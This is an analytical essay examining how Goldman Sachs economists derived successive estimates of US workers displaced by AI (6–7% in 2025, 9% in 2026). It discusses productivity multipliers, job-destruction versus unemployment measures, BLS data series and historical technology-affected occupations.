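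Economists at the Bank for International Settlements also used 1.5 points a year in a 2024 study, but they took the figure from existing literature, including the Goldman report, so the study does not independently support Goldman's number.

The highest forecasts assume that AI will eventually be able to do nearly all work. Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled full automation within 20 years and got economic growth of about 18% a year, with wages falling by about 85%. A model from the research group Epoch AI gave growth of 30% a year by 2035, although its lead author, Ege Erdil, did not expect growth that fast in the US over the next ten years. Goldman's multiplier is of no use in these cases because it comes from periods when displaced workers could move to jobs that machines couldn't do. Applying it to these growth rates would soon give a displacement figure of more than 100% of the workforce.

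### How displacement changes with the uplift

The table shows the effect of the productivity assumption within a narrower range, using the multiplier of 0.6 and a labor force of about 167 million.

| Productivity uplift | Workers displaced | Number of workers | Forecast of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5 million | Goldman's path to 2034 (6.1% of GDP) |
| 15% | 9% | 15 million | Goldman's baseline |
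| 30% | 18% | 30 million | Goldman's 2023 scenario with much more powerful AI (29%) |

The productivity uplift is a much larger source of uncertainty in Goldman's estimate than the multiplier. Each percentage point of uplift adds or removes about one million displaced workers, and using Penn Wharton's forecast for 2035 would reduce the total to only about 1.5 million. Lowering the multiplier from 0.6 to 0.5, the bottom of Goldman's range, would reduce displacement from 9% to 7.5%.

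The 15% may also not be the right number to multiply. 赵 describes two estimates of how productivity gains affect job losses, one for the whole economy and one that compares industries. The industry estimate used changes in TFP and gave a multiplier of about 0.6. If that means 0.6 percentage points of displacement for each 1% gain in TFP, it should be applied to Goldman's TFP gain of 9.2%, which would put displacement at 5.5%. The whole-economy estimate, which gave 0.5–0.6, appears to use labor productivity and so fits the 15% better.

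## How did Goldman reach 6–7% in 2025?

Briggs and Dong published the 6–7% estimate in August 2025 in *Quantifying the Risks of AI-Related Job Displacement*. Rogelberg (2025) covered the paper for *Fortune* in *Goldman Sachs economist warns Gen Z tech workers are first on the chopping block*. Briggs and Dong kept the 15% productivity forecast but judged the risk to each occupation in a new way. Five months later, they repeated the 6–7% estimate but explained it with a different calculation.

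### How Briggs and Dong judged the occupations

In 2023, Goldman treated a job as replaceable if AI could do at least half of its work. In 2025, Briggs and Dong examined more than 800 occupations to see whether productivity gains from AI would put people out of work. Goldman's public article on the study lists four of the factors they considered: how repetitive the tasks are, what happens if AI makes a mistake, how the tasks are connected, and how much the exposed tasks are worth compared with prevailing wages.

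Two jobs with the same exposure can therefore carry different risks of displacement. Suppose AI could do half of a telemarketer's work and half of a pharmacist's. The telemarketer makes the same pitch all day, and a mistake might lose one sale, while a pharmacist's mistake could kill someone. A pharmacist's tasks are also hard to separate, because checking a dose means knowing what else the patient takes. Goldman put telemarketers among the occupations at highest risk and pharmacists among those at lowest.

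The wage factor is harder to interpret. It could mean that a job is at risk if AI takes over the tasks that justify the salary, or that automation has to save enough in wages to be worth buying. If it means the first, the risk may be to pay more than to jobs. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Impact the Labor Market*, another transcript of the June 2026 podcast, the MIT researcher Neil Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of their work, which was knowing the city. Many more people could then do the job, so wages fell but the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreaders' work, which left fewer proofreaders with higher pay.

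Besides telemarketers, Goldman's high-risk group included computer programmers, accountants and auditors, legal and administrative assistants, customer service representatives, proofreaders and copy editors, and credit analysts. The low-risk group included air traffic controllers, chief executives, radiologists, residential advisors, photographers and members of the clergy.

In the 2023 results, computer and mathematical occupations were less exposed than community and social services, the group that includes the clergy. In the 2025 lists, programmers were near the top for risk and the clergy near the bottom. A priest can use AI to draft a sermon or answer letters without becoming replaceable.

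Goldman's public article doesn't give the weights for these factors or the assumptions behind its range of 3% to 14%. In Goldman's later article, *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt*, the economist Elsie Peng combined an earlier "AI displacement score" with an International Monetary Fund index of how far AI can help workers whose jobs still need human judgment and interpersonal skills. Goldman described this as more detailed than earlier research because it separated replacing workers from helping them. The earlier score probably came from the August 2025 study. If so, that study may have overstated the risk in jobs where AI both replaces and helps workers.

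### Jobs at risk from the AI uses of 2025

Briggs and Dong also estimated that 2.5% of US employment would be at risk if businesses across the economy adopted the uses of AI that already existed in mid-2025. The estimate assumes that employment falls in proportion to efficiency gains. Under this assumption, a call center that saves 20% of its staff time would cut 20% of its staff, even if it could have used the time to answer more calls.

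*Goldman: Stories of Workforce Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, converted the 2.5% into 4.2 million people, based on a workforce of 168 million. If the 2.5% and the 6–7% are comparable, more than half of the displacement Goldman forecast depended on uses of AI that businesses had not yet developed.

The commentary described the 2.5% as the effect of applying AI "at its current capability level" everywhere. Goldman's estimate was narrower, since a model can usually do many things that no company has yet built into its operations. The commentary also put the 6–7% at "the outer edge of possibility", although this was Goldman's baseline and the top of its range was twice as high.

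The 2.5% estimate is now out of date because companies have added many uses of AI since 2025 that would raise it, such as agents that carry out long programming tasks with little supervision. Wider adoption of the earlier uses would not change the estimate, which already assumed that businesses everywhere would adopt them.

### The effect of earlier technologies on unemployment

In 2025, Briggs and Dong found no significant relationship between AI exposure and job growth, unemployment or layoffs across the economy, so they had little basis for a forecast in AI's effects to date. But they had evidence that each percentage point of productivity growth from earlier technologies had typically raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points, and that this effect had disappeared after two years.

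This is frictional unemployment, which is temporary and occurs while displaced workers look or train for new jobs. In a labor force of 168 million, a technology that raised productivity by 1% would leave about 500,000 more people unemployed at the peak. Two years later, unemployment would be back where it would have been without the technology.

The restriction to growth from technology matters because productivity can also rise when companies lay off their least productive workers in a recession. Job losses cause the productivity gain in those periods, so including them would exaggerate the job losses caused by technology. Goldman did not explain in its public article how Briggs and Dong separated the two kinds of growth.

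Applying the 0.3 figure to AI comes close to Goldman's forecast that unemployment would rise by half a point during the transition. A 15% productivity gain spread evenly over ten years is 1.5% a year, and 1.5 times 0.3 is 0.45 points. The match is rough because the effects of successive years would overlap and businesses are unlikely to adopt AI at a steady pace.

Multiplying 0.3 by the full 15% instead gives 4.5 points, but unemployment would rise by that much only if the whole productivity gain arrived at once. If the gain were spread over a decade, the effect of the early gains would fade before the later ones arrived.

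### The January 2026 calculation

In January 2026, Briggs and Dong again forecast displacement of 6–7% in *How Concerned Should We Be About a Job Apocalypse?* This time, in a passage that Edwards quotes, they derived the figure from the 15% productivity gain and "the historical relationship between technologically driven productivity gains and job loss". The passage does not mention repetitive tasks, costly errors or any other feature of particular occupations.

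For this calculation to give 6–7%, each 1% of productivity growth has to displace between 0.40% and 0.47% of workers. In June 2026, Briggs used the same calculation with a larger multiplier and got 9%.

AEI's *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) describes the January report differently, presenting the 6–7% as the result of translating exposure into employment outcomes and using the historical relationship only to explain the temporary rise in unemployment. Briggs and Dong's own words are better evidence than AEI's summary of them. But the January report also restated that AI could automate a quarter of US work hours, so a reader could easily connect the 6–7% with exposure.

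The timetable may also have changed. Moran (2025), in *Goldman Sachs: AI Raising Unemployment for Young Tech Workers*, reports that Goldman's August 2025 estimate covered 10 to 15 years, whereas the January report assumed roughly a decade. Displacing 10 to 12 million workers would mean about 700,000 to 800,000 a year over 15 years, or 1 million to 1.2 million a year over ten.

### Which calculation produced the number?

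According to PYMNTS's coverage of the June 2026 revision, another explanation is that Goldman's previous estimate had looked at the "stock" of unemployed workers. Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* similarly describes the revised method as covering more than people who are already unemployed. The article adds little independent support, because it may rely on the same coverage and its arithmetic is inexact. It attributes the 15 million to a multiplier of about half a point, which would give 7.5% of workers, or about 12.5 million.

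Goldman's August article connects the 6–7% with the study of occupations, the January report with historical job losses, and the June coverage with unemployment. Goldman's public descriptions of the estimate do not include the full calculation, but its published multipliers make some explanations more likely than others.

| Measure | Points per 1% of productivity growth | Result for a 15% gain |
|---|---|---|
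| Unemployment, as published in August 2025 | 0.3 | 4.5% |
| Unemployment, as published in October 2026 | 0.3–0.4 | 4.5–6% |
| Multiplier needed for the January 2026 estimate | 0.40–0.47 | 6–7% |
| Job destruction, as published in June 2026 | 0.5–0.6 | 7.5–9% |

The October range comes from 赵. Multiplying its upper end, 0.4, by 15 gives 6%, the bottom of Goldman's estimate. Rounding could explain the rest, since a multiplier published as 0.4 could be as high as 0.45, which gives 6.75%. The January number could therefore be the unemployment multiplier times 15, as the June coverage implies. If so, "job loss" was a loose description, because many people who lose their jobs are never counted as unemployed.

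Goldman's unemployment forecasts are also consistent with a multiplier of 0.4 in January. Goldman forecast a rise of half a point in August and 0.6 points in January, while its productivity forecast stayed at 15%. In the simple calculation above, productivity growth of 1.5% a year raises unemployment by 0.45 points with a multiplier of 0.3 and by 0.6 points with a multiplier of 0.4. Briggs and Dong may have re-estimated the multiplier between the two forecasts, but this is only weak evidence because both forecasts are rounded.

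The same explanation does not work for August, when Goldman published a multiplier of 0.3. Even if that was 0.35 before rounding, it would give only about 5%.

Briggs also seems to have treated displacement and unemployment as separate quantities at the time. In a podcast recorded on 31 July 2025, Goldman Sachs' *AI Exchanges* (2025), he considered what would happen if AI displaced all of these workers within one to three years. Moran reports that Briggs said displacing 7% that quickly would raise unemployment by 2 to 2.5 percentage points. He started with the number of displaced workers and assumed roughly a third would be unemployed at the peak. If the 7% had been the sum of yearly increases in unemployment, a one-year transition would have raised unemployment by about 7 points.

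The range of 3% to 14% is less informative than it looks. Briggs and Dong may have produced it by changing the point at which an occupation counts as replaceable, since the 2023 results were very sensitive to that choice. But 3 is half of 6 and 14 is twice 7, so they may have halved and doubled their baseline instead.

The best-fitting explanation is that the August figure came from the study of occupations, and the January figure from multiplying 15% by an unemployment multiplier of slightly more than 0.4. The "stock" in the June coverage would then refer to the January calculation. This is an inference, and its main weakness is that two different methods would have had to produce the same range five months apart.

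A simpler explanation would be that Goldman used the historical calculation from the start and studied occupations only to see where the losses would fall. That would explain why the number did not change, but not how a multiplier of 0.3 could have produced it. In its August article, Goldman also called the 6–7% the team's "baseline assumption", which may mean that Briggs and Dong used their judgment to choose it after considering several kinds of evidence.

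### Why the match with 2023 proves little

The 6–7% is also close to the 7% that Goldman published in 2023, but the 2023 figure depended on a 50% cut-off that Hatzius and colleagues had assumed for illustration. With a different cut-off, the two estimates would not have matched, so their closeness does not mean that separate methods confirmed the same answer.

Estimates with similar totals can also differ on which workers lose their jobs. Goldman's 2023 method put many legal and office jobs above the line, and its 2025 high-risk group includes assistants in both fields. But the 2025 group also includes programmers, whose occupational category had only slightly above-average exposure in 2023. Without the full results for each occupation, it is impossible to tell how much the two groups overlap.

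The January calculation partly depends on the 2023 figure too, because the 15% productivity forecast includes a small contribution from displacing 7% of workers. Without that contribution, the January multiplier would give roughly 5–6%. Briggs also worked on all three reports, so he knew the earlier result when he and Dong chose their assumptions for the later ones.

A stronger test would be to apply both methods to an earlier technology, such as the personal computer, and compare the results with the jobs people actually lost.

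## Why did the estimate rise to 9% in June 2026?

According to PYMNTS, the estimate rose because Goldman switched from counting workers who are unemployed at a given time to counting workers who lose their jobs over a period. The new method gives a larger number because more people lose a job over two years than are unemployed from those job losses at any one time. Goldman's forecast that AI will raise productivity by 15% stayed the same.

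The new method uses the job destruction rate, the number of jobs lost over a period as a share of employment. Briggs estimated that each 1% of technology-driven productivity growth raises this rate by 0.5–0.6 percentage points over the following two years. Multiplying this increase by 15 gives displacement of 7.5–9%.

### Only the top of the range gives 9%

The bottom of the range corresponds to about 12.5 million people and the middle to almost 14 million. Briggs did not explain on the podcast why he used the top of the range, although an industry-level estimate in his October note later came out at about 0.6. PYMNTS's wording, "over 9%", would need a multiplier slightly above 0.6, which is possible because Goldman rounds its numbers and would also report 0.64 as 0.6.

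PYMNTS describes the effect as a "0.5% to 0.6% increase" in the job destruction rate, which could also mean a proportional increase. If 29 million jobs disappear in a normal year, a proportional increase of 0.5% would add only 145,000, and a 15% productivity gain would displace about 2 million workers. 卜 gives the increase in percentage points, which is the only reading that leads to 15 million displaced workers, and describes it as a cumulative total for the two years. If the rate were instead 0.5–0.6 points higher in each year, 15–18% of workers would be displaced.

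For each 1% of productivity growth, about 800,000 to 1 million more workers lose their jobs over two years. On Briggs's figures, about 58 million jobs disappear in that time anyway, so technology adds less than 2% to the normal total. An effect this small is hard to measure in historical data, so the range of 0.5–0.6 looks narrow.

### Why job losses exceed unemployment

Suppose an insurance company replaces 100 claims processors with software in January. The table follows them through the year, using invented numbers.

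| End of month | Jobs lost since January | Unemployed | In new jobs | Out of the labor force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100 | 65 | 30 | 5 |
| June | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| December | 100 | 10 | 75 | 15 |

The flow is 100 whenever anyone measures it, but the stock of unemployed workers falls from 65 to 10. Most of the workers leave the unemployment count because they find jobs. Others leave because they retire, return to college or give up looking. The official definition of unemployment covers only people who are available for work and have either looked for it recently or are waiting for a recall. A processor who arranges a new job before the last day at the insurer never enters the count.

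According to 赵, Goldman thinks unemployment understates the effect of technology on jobs for the same two reasons, quick rehiring and departures from the labor force. Departures can even make the labor market look healthier. The US unemployment rate fell to 4.2% in June 2026 mainly because people had stopped looking for work, the Miami Herald reported.

Goldman's June report gives a multiplier of 0.3–0.4 for unemployment and 0.5–0.6 for job destruction. If the low ends of the two ranges belong together and so do the high ends, the rise in unemployment is about 60–67% of the job losses. That percentage isn't the share of displaced workers who become unemployed, because unemployment also includes people who never had a job to lose, such as graduates looking for work while employers are hiring less. If a technology mostly stopped employers from hiring, job losses could be smaller than the rise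 in unemployment.

### Did Goldman become more pessimistic about AI?

The revision does not by itself mean that Goldman thinks AI has become more disruptive. If Briggs and Dong had used the new multiplier in January 2026, they would have got 7.5–9%. The multiplier is based on the effects of earlier technologies, so news about AI in the first half of 2026 could not have changed it.

Briggs's unemployment forecasts give little sign that the higher estimate reflected a change of opinion. In January, he and Dong expected unemployment to rise by 0.6 points, and in June he expected a rise of less than one point in any given year. Lichtenberg was right that Briggs had been raising the estimate "for a while", though his description makes the increase sound like such a change.

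Other parts of the June report were more worrying. They cited falling employment in the industries that use AI most, and a growing number of layoffs that companies blamed on AI, as evidence that AI's predicted effect on jobs had begun. Those data may have made Goldman's economists more concerned, but they are not part of the 9% calculation.

Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, had played down fears of mass unemployment only weeks before the report. His view is compatible with the report's estimate of job displacement, since he was talking about people left without work.

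The flow is the better measure of displacement because displacement includes workers who soon find another job. If the January estimate did come from unemployment, it was too low for what Goldman said it was measuring, and the new figure corrects that. But part of the increase comes from Goldman's choice of the highest multiplier. With the lowest, the estimate would have risen only from 6–7% to 7.5%.

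### Which job losses does Goldman count?

Economists measure job loss in several ways, and PYMNTS, 卜 and 赵 describe Goldman's method without naming the data Goldman used. One clue to the data is Briggs's figure of 29 million jobs destroyed a year, from the Goldman Sachs podcast.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes two main sets of data on these movements. Business Employment Dynamics, which uses employers' unemployment insurance records, adds up the jobs lost at workplaces that shrink or close. That total has recently been 7 to 8 million a quarter, or about 30 million a year. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey counts people who leave their jobs for any reason. It records more than 60 million separations a year, of which about 20 million are layoffs and other dismissals. Only the Business Employment Dynamics total is close to Briggs's 29 million.

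赵's description of the October note partly supports this. For the industry-level estimate, 赵 uses Chinese terms that correspond to "gross job losses" and "job gains", the categories in Business Employment Dynamics. But for the whole economy, 赵 pairs job losses with a hiring rate, which that series does not contain. Business Employment Dynamics is probably the source of the multiplier, but Goldman may have combined several sources.

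The choice of data determines whether quits count. The table shows how four events at a bank branch would appear in each measure if nothing else changed there that quarter.

| Event | Separations | Layoffs | Jobs destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teller quits and the branch hires another | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A teller quits and the branch leaves the position empty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The branch lays off a teller | 1 | 1 | 1 |
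| The branch lays off a teller and hires a mortgage adviser | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Job destruction therefore includes a quit only if the employer doesn't fill the position. This fits Briggs's description of 15 million workers "leaving or being displaced". It also means that some of the 15 million may have chosen to quit or retire from jobs that their employers then eliminated.

The last row has the opposite effect. The teller has lost a job to technology, but the branch employs as many people as before, so the data show no job destruction. If companies respond to AI mainly by replacing one kind of worker with another at the same site, Goldman's measure would miss much of the displacement. Another study in the October note used separations for particular occupations, which Zhao says include both quits and dismissals. That measure would count the teller in every row of the table.

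Business Employment Dynamics also covers only private employers, which have about 135 million workers. Nine percent of that is about 12 million. If this was Goldman's source, the figure of 15 million depends on the assumption that AI will displace government employees and the self-employed at the same rate as private-sector employees.

### How economists separate technology from the business cycle

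The multiplier depends on identifying which productivity growth came from technology, because output per hour also changes with demand. When orders fall, a factory may keep skilled workers even though they have less to do, so output per hour drops even though its machines haven't changed. When orders return, the same workers produce more per hour, and the factory has little reason to lay anyone off. A simple comparison of productivity and employment would then make technology look harmless to jobs. Recessions can have the opposite effect. When employers lay off less productive workers, average productivity rises as jobs are lost, which makes technology look harmful to jobs.

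Economists often start with total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 2%. If labor receives 62% of income and capital 38%, the extra hours and capital account for 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 2 = 1.38 percentage points of the growth. The remaining 1.62 points are TFP growth.

Some of that remainder may still reflect the business cycle, since a busy company runs its machines longer and its staff work harder. Economists estimate this change in utilization and subtract it as well. If utilization accounts for 1 point in the example, 0.6 points remain as a measure of technology. 赵 reports that Goldman used utilization-adjusted TFP in its industry-level estimate.

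Another approach uses a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each economic variable from recent values of all the variables. The prediction errors combine the effects of interest rates, oil prices, new technology and much else. Lubik, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, identifies a technology shock as the one that explains the most error in long-range forecasts of TFP. The reasoning is that an invention affects productivity for much longer than a recession, whose effects last a few years.

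Once economists have identified such shocks, they can estimate what usually happens to jobs afterward. Suppose a shock raises productivity by 0.5%, and over the next eight quarters the quarterly job destruction rate is above normal by 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.015 percentage points. These increases add up to 0.275 points, and dividing that total by 0.5 gives a multiplier of 0.55, the middle of Goldman's range.

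This method can identify persistent changes in productivity, but it cannot prove that machines or software caused them. Lubik writes that the nature of technology shocks "remains elusive". A company that moves its least productive work abroad may also raise its measured productivity for many years, and the workers it dismisses would be counted as displaced by technology. If Goldman's data include many such cases, the multiplier is a poor estimate of automation's effect on jobs.

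Lubik also asks whether it matters if people see a technological change coming. It probably does for AI, because an employer that expects software to take over some of its work in two years can stop filling vacancies now, eliminating jobs before the productivity gain appears. A multiplier based only on the two years after an unexpected change would miss those losses.

Goldman discloses little about its method. Briggs mentioned only a "historical elasticity" on the podcast, and Goldman Sachs' web page for the June report does not describe a method. 赵 calls the economy-wide estimate a model of technology shocks, which suggests a vector autoregression or something similar, but does not give the equations, the years of data or the margin of error. An outside economist could use these accounts to check the multiplication by 15 but not to reproduce the 0.5–0.6.

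The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank focused on workers' pay and conditions, disputes the link between technology and job loss. It argues that productivity growth has not historically come with higher unemployment. Goldman's results can be consistent with that history, because the rise in unemployment Goldman found is temporary, and strong demand can hide it by raising productivity and employment together. Many workers can also lose their jobs while unemployment stays low, provided that other employers are hiring.

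The institute also blames the weak position of American workers on institutional changes, including the decline of unions, the erosion of the minimum wage and a shift in economic policy. If workers' bargaining power affects whether a company uses new technology to cut jobs, the multiplier partly reflects the institutions of the period Goldman studied. The same productivity gain could then displace more or fewer workers depending on how strong unions are.

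### Can Goldman add up fifteen small shocks?

Multiplying by 15 treats AI as fifteen separate productivity gains of 1%, each with the same effect on jobs. This calculation suits the new measure better than it suited unemployment, because increases in unemployment fade and so cannot be added up across years. If productivity rises by 1.5% a year, each year's gain eventually leads to job losses equal to 0.9% of workers. The effects of successive years overlap, but each job loss is counted once, so ten years of gains add up to 9%.

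The pace Goldman forecast is also within historical experience, since Hatzius and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity about as fast as the electric motor and the personal computer did. If the same 15% gain came in three years, productivity would rise by an extra 5% a year. Probably few if any of the shocks used to estimate the multiplier were that large. Displaced workers would then be looking for jobs at the same time as many others, and companies whose customers had lost income might make further cuts.

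Even at the slower pace, the effect would probably vary from year to year. Lichtenberg, citing the October note, reports that technology raised unemployment by an additional 0.1–0.2 percentage points when the national unemployment rate was already rising. If job destruction follows the same pattern, the same 15% productivity gain would displace more workers in a decade with a long recession than in one without.

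The two-year limit also makes the multiplier overstate how much AI adds to job losses in the long run, because some of the jobs lost after a productivity gain would have disappeared a few years later anyway. For example, if AI causes a struggling travel agency to close in 2028 instead of 2031, the multiplier includes the losses in 2028 but not the closure that no longer happens in 2031. On the other hand, the multiplier may miss most of the cuts at a company that takes five years to reorganize around a new technology.

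The total also counts job losses, while Briggs speaks of 15 million workers. Someone who loses one job to AI in 2028 and another in 2033 counts twice. If the losses fell at random across a workforce of 167 million, 15 million job losses would affect about 14.4 million different people. If they all fell on one quarter of the workforce, and displaced workers kept taking jobs within that quarter, they would affect about 12.6 million. These assumptions are simple, but workers could realistically move from one exposed office job to another.

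None of these problems makes the multiplication useless. They make 9% a rough estimate even if AI affects jobs exactly as earlier technologies did.

### Will AI displace workers at the same rate?

If a company becomes 1% more productive and its output does not change, it needs about 1% fewer workers, so the multiplier is 1. If it can sell 1% more, it can keep everyone, and the multiplier is 0. Goldman's multiplier of 0.5–0.6 is roughly what would result if companies turned a little over half of their productivity gains into job cuts and the rest into extra output. The multiplier can exceed 1 when an efficient company takes customers from its competitors, because the competitors' job losses count even if the efficient company hires as many people as they lose.

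The range of 0.5–0.6 comes from past data, so it may not hold for AI. The table shows how other multipliers would change the estimate for a 15% productivity gain.

| Multiplier | Workers displaced | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5% | 7.5 million |
| 0.6 | 9% | 15 million |
| 0.8 | 12% | 20 million |
| 1.0 | 15% | 25 million |

The main reason to expect a higher multiplier is that AI can do many kinds of cognitive work. In Fortune (2026), Edwards asked whether computers might replace people who think for a living the way the combustion engine replaced horses. Earlier office technologies left people plenty of other cognitive work. A typist replaced by a word processor could become a receptionist or a bookkeeper, but an AI system that can type a letter may also be able to answer the phone and keep the accounts.

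A technology that can do more kinds of work should also produce a larger productivity gain, which Goldman's calculation includes separately, so breadth alone does not necessarily raise the multiplier. The multiplier rises only if AI eliminates more jobs for each 1% gain in productivity. This could happen if AI takes over whole jobs more often than earlier software did, or if customers have little use for the additional output. The horse comparison is a better argument against Briggs's expectation that displaced workers will find new jobs, because horses had no other work to move into.

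Neil Thompson, the MIT researcher on the podcast, gave a reason to expect a lower multiplier. He said that Excel and databases do a narrow range of tasks with essentially perfect reliability, so a company can build them into a process and stop thinking about them. AI can do a far broader range of tasks but makes mistakes, so Thompson expects it to be more useful as a tool for workers than as an independent part of a process.

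Suppose 20 clerks process 10,000 invoices a month, and their company buys an AI system that gets 98% of them right. If nobody can tell which 200 are wrong, someone has to check all 10,000. If checking takes a quarter as long as processing, the company still needs five clerks. If the system instead marks 500 invoices as doubtful, and these include all its errors, one clerk can process them by hand. With the same accuracy, the system displaces 15 clerks in the first case and 19 in the second.

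AI's unreliability therefore protects some jobs, but 15 or 19 of the 20 clerks are still at risk. Whether they keep their jobs depends on demand for what the company sells. Thompson described a team of five in which two roles disappear, the other three people become more productive, and the business then grows and hires more. His argument is likely to weaken as AI models become more accurate and better at detecting their own mistakes.

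Thompson's other evidence is more durable. He pointed out that companies could have automated many routine tasks from the 1980s onward but have automated only a fraction of them. Even a capable system needs access to the right information, such as a patient's medical records, and has to cost less than the worker. But these obstacles mainly reduce or delay the productivity gain, so they would lower the number of displaced workers without necessarily changing how many lose their jobs for each 1% gain in productivity.

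Thompson did not claim to know the overall effect on employment. He acknowledged that AI processes information in a more human-like way than earlier technologies did, and he saw this as a reason for somewhat more concern. The evidence he and Edwards offer does not show whether the multiplier for AI will be above or below 0.6, but it does show that Goldman's range is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty.

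Briggs defended the size of the estimate by comparing it to the automation and reallocation of workers in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The comparison is not fully independent of the estimate, because Goldman's forecast already assumes a productivity gain similar to the personal computer's. Applying the same multiplier to the same gain will always give about 9%. PYMNTS also reports that Goldman expects AI to raise productivity more than earlier technologies did, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast that only matches the computer boom.

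A real test would compare actual job destruction in those years with what would have happened without computers. Computers contributed to the job losses, but it is difficult to measure how many they caused because so much else affected employment. Unemployment fell to about 4% in 2000 during an investment boom, then passed 6% in 2003 after a recession, while American factories were closing because of imports from China.

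The comparison is also less reassuring than Briggs suggested. Acemoglu told Nathan that "there is no general law of economics" requiring job creation to match job destruction. He said creation exceeded destruction in the 1950s, 1960s and early 1970s but has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s. Workers without a college degree suffered most, and the share of men in this group with jobs fell considerably. Acemoglu thinks a repeat of that period, this time with losses in office work, would be enough to cause the limited net job losses he expects from AI.

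## What did the October 2026 report add?

In his note of 22 October 2026, Briggs kept the displacement estimate at 9% but now described it as a maximum. He still assumed that AI would eventually raise productivity by 15% in the US and other developed economies.

Most of the new material is historical. Briggs measured the effects of earlier technologies across the whole economy, by industry, and in 25 occupations that technology had hit hard. He also estimated how much a slowdown in hiring would reduce employment, and found that companies have mostly automated work during recessions.

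### The economy and its industries

The economy-wide model tracks how unemployment, job losses and hiring change after technology raises productivity. The June report had given the results for unemployment and job losses, as 卜 reported at the time. In October, Briggs repeated those results, added one for hiring, and ran a second model that compares industries. The table shows the effect of each 1% gain in productivity, in percentage points, as reported by 赵.

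| Measure | Whole economy | By industry |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Up 0.3–0.4 | Up 0.3–0.4 |
| Job loss rate | Up 0.5–0.6 | Up about 0.6 |
| Hiring | Down about 0.2 | Down about 0.2 |

The job losses are cumulative, while the economy-wide rise in unemployment is a peak that fades after about two years. In the last row, the economy-wide figure is the hiring rate, but the industry figure seems to be the rate at which employers add jobs.

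To see how an industry comparison works, suppose productivity grows by 3% in trucking and 1% in hotels, after adjusting for how intensively each industry uses its staff and equipment. Over the next two years, the job loss rate rises by 1.2 percentage points more in trucking than in hotels. Dividing 1.2 by the two-point difference in productivity growth gives a multiplier of 0.6. Both industries face the same interest rates and national recessions, so economists using this method are less likely to mistake the effects of the business cycle for those of technology.

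The method can still produce a multiplier that is too low or too high. When travelers began booking flights on airline websites, airlines became more productive, but travel agencies lost the jobs. An industry comparison would not link those job losses to the airlines' productivity gain, so the multiplier would be too low. But if cheaper trucking leaves shoppers with more money for restaurants, fewer restaurants close. That widens the gap in job losses between trucking and restaurants, which makes the multiplier too high for the economy as a whole.

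The two models' results may also be further apart than they appear, because the industry model uses total factor productivity. If Goldman did not convert that model's result to labor productivity, the industry multiplier implies displacement of about 5.5%, not 9%.

### Does slower hiring bring the total to 12%?

Briggs estimated that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%. This matches the hiring result in the table, since 15 × 0.2 = 3. The 0.2 is rounded and could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so the reduction could be between 2.25% and 3.75%.

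Three percent of a workforce of 167 million is 5 million people. Over ten years, that would mean about 42,000 fewer hires a month. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that US employers made 5.4 million hires in September 2026, so the reduction would be less than 1% of normal hiring. It would matter most to people looking for a first job, who aren't counted in the 9%.

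Adding the 3% to the 9% gives 12%, or 20 million workers. Adding the two figures is correct for a single company. If an insurer with a stable staff of 1,000 cuts 90 jobs and hires 30 fewer people than usual, it ends up with 880 employees.

It is misleading for the whole economy, because a displaced worker who finds a new job also counts as a hire. If all 90 people from the insurer find work at other, expanding companies, those companies make 90 extra hires, and total hiring rises by 60 even though the insurer hired 30 fewer. For total hiring to fall by 30, employment across the economy would have to be 120 lower. Briggs expects displaced workers to find new jobs in the long run, so he is not forecasting that employment will end up 12% lower.

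His unemployment results also count against adding the two figures. Added together, job losses of 0.5–0.6% and a hiring shortfall of 0.2% for each 1% gain in productivity would reduce employment by 0.7–0.8%. But unemployment rises by only 0.3–0.4 points at its peak, so the other workers, about 0.4% of the total, would have to leave the labor force. After two years, when the effect on unemployment has faded, the full 0.7–0.8% would have to be out of the labor force. If technology raised productivity by 1% a year, this would remove about a fifth of American workers from the labor force over 30 years, and nothing like that has happened.

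Double counting may explain part of the discrepancy. When a bank teller quits and the branch leaves the position empty, data on job destruction show one more job lost, and data on hiring show one fewer hire than usual. Employment has fallen by one, but adding the two figures gives a loss of two. This problem arises if Goldman took job losses and hires from different sources, which seems likely.

The two figures are therefore more useful separately. Up to 15 million people could lose their jobs, and employers could make about 5 million fewer hires than they otherwise would. Some people would be affected by both. For example, a bookkeeper who loses her job might be out of work longer because fewer companies are hiring.

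### The 25 occupations

For his third method, Briggs looked at what happened to 25 occupations after a new technology reduced the need for workers. Most of them are office jobs.

| Type of work | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Records and finance | File clerks, order clerks, payroll clerks, shipping clerks, data entry workers, bookkeepers, bill collectors, insurance underwriters |
| Text and printing | Typists, proofreaders, typesetters, prepress technicians, bookbinders |
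| Equipment and communications | Computer operators, office machine operators, telephone operators, dispatchers, mail sorters |
| Serving customers | Bank tellers, cashiers, travel agents |
| Film and photography | Photo processors, movie projectionists |
| Outdoor and dock work | Meter readers, longshoremen |

Employment in these occupations fell by an average of about 25% in the five years after the technology arrived, or 5.6% a year. Photo processors had the largest decline, losing nearly 60% of their jobs, or about 17% a year, as digital photography replaced film. Zhao links other declines to electronic documents (file clerks), remote meters (meter readers) and online booking (travel agents).

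Looking at occupations instead of comparing industries can reveal job losses even when the productivity gain occurred in another industry. For example, digital camera makers were in a different industry from photo labs, but the employment data still showed the loss of photo processors' jobs.

Briggs chose these 25 occupations because technology had hit them hard, so the 25% is a poor guide to what technology does to a typical occupation. The list leaves out taxi drivers, whose numbers rose after satellite navigation arrived, and an average that included such cases would be lower. Goldman therefore treats the sample as closer to an upper bound for the jobs that AI affects most.

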